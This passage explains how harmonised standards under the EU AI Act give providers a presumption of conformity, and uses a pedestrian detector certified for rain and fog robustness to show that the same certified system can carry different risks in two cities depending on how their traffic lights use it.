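Following a harmonised standard could legally replace part of the justification. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, a provider who follows it can presume that its system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act that the standard covers. A standard on robustness would therefore help with Article 15, but the provider would still have to manage risk under Article 9.

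There is also a good engineering case for standard tests. If every manufacturer had to justify every measurement from first principles, small firms would struggle and assessors would see hundreds of arguments of uneven quality. A committee could instead justify a test once for a narrow class of products, by showing that devices that pass it rarely cause harm in a defined use. Passing would then be strong evidence of safety, because the committee would already have made and checked the inference.

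The committee could do this only if the products and their surroundings were similar enough. Suppose two cities buy the same pedestrian detector, with the same certificate for passing a robustness test with artificial rain and fog. In one city, the lights always hold traffic long enough for a slow walker to cross, and the detector only adds extra time. If it misses someone in the rain, she usually still gets across. In the other city, the lights release traffic as soon as the detector reports an empty crossing, so the same miss could send cars towards her.
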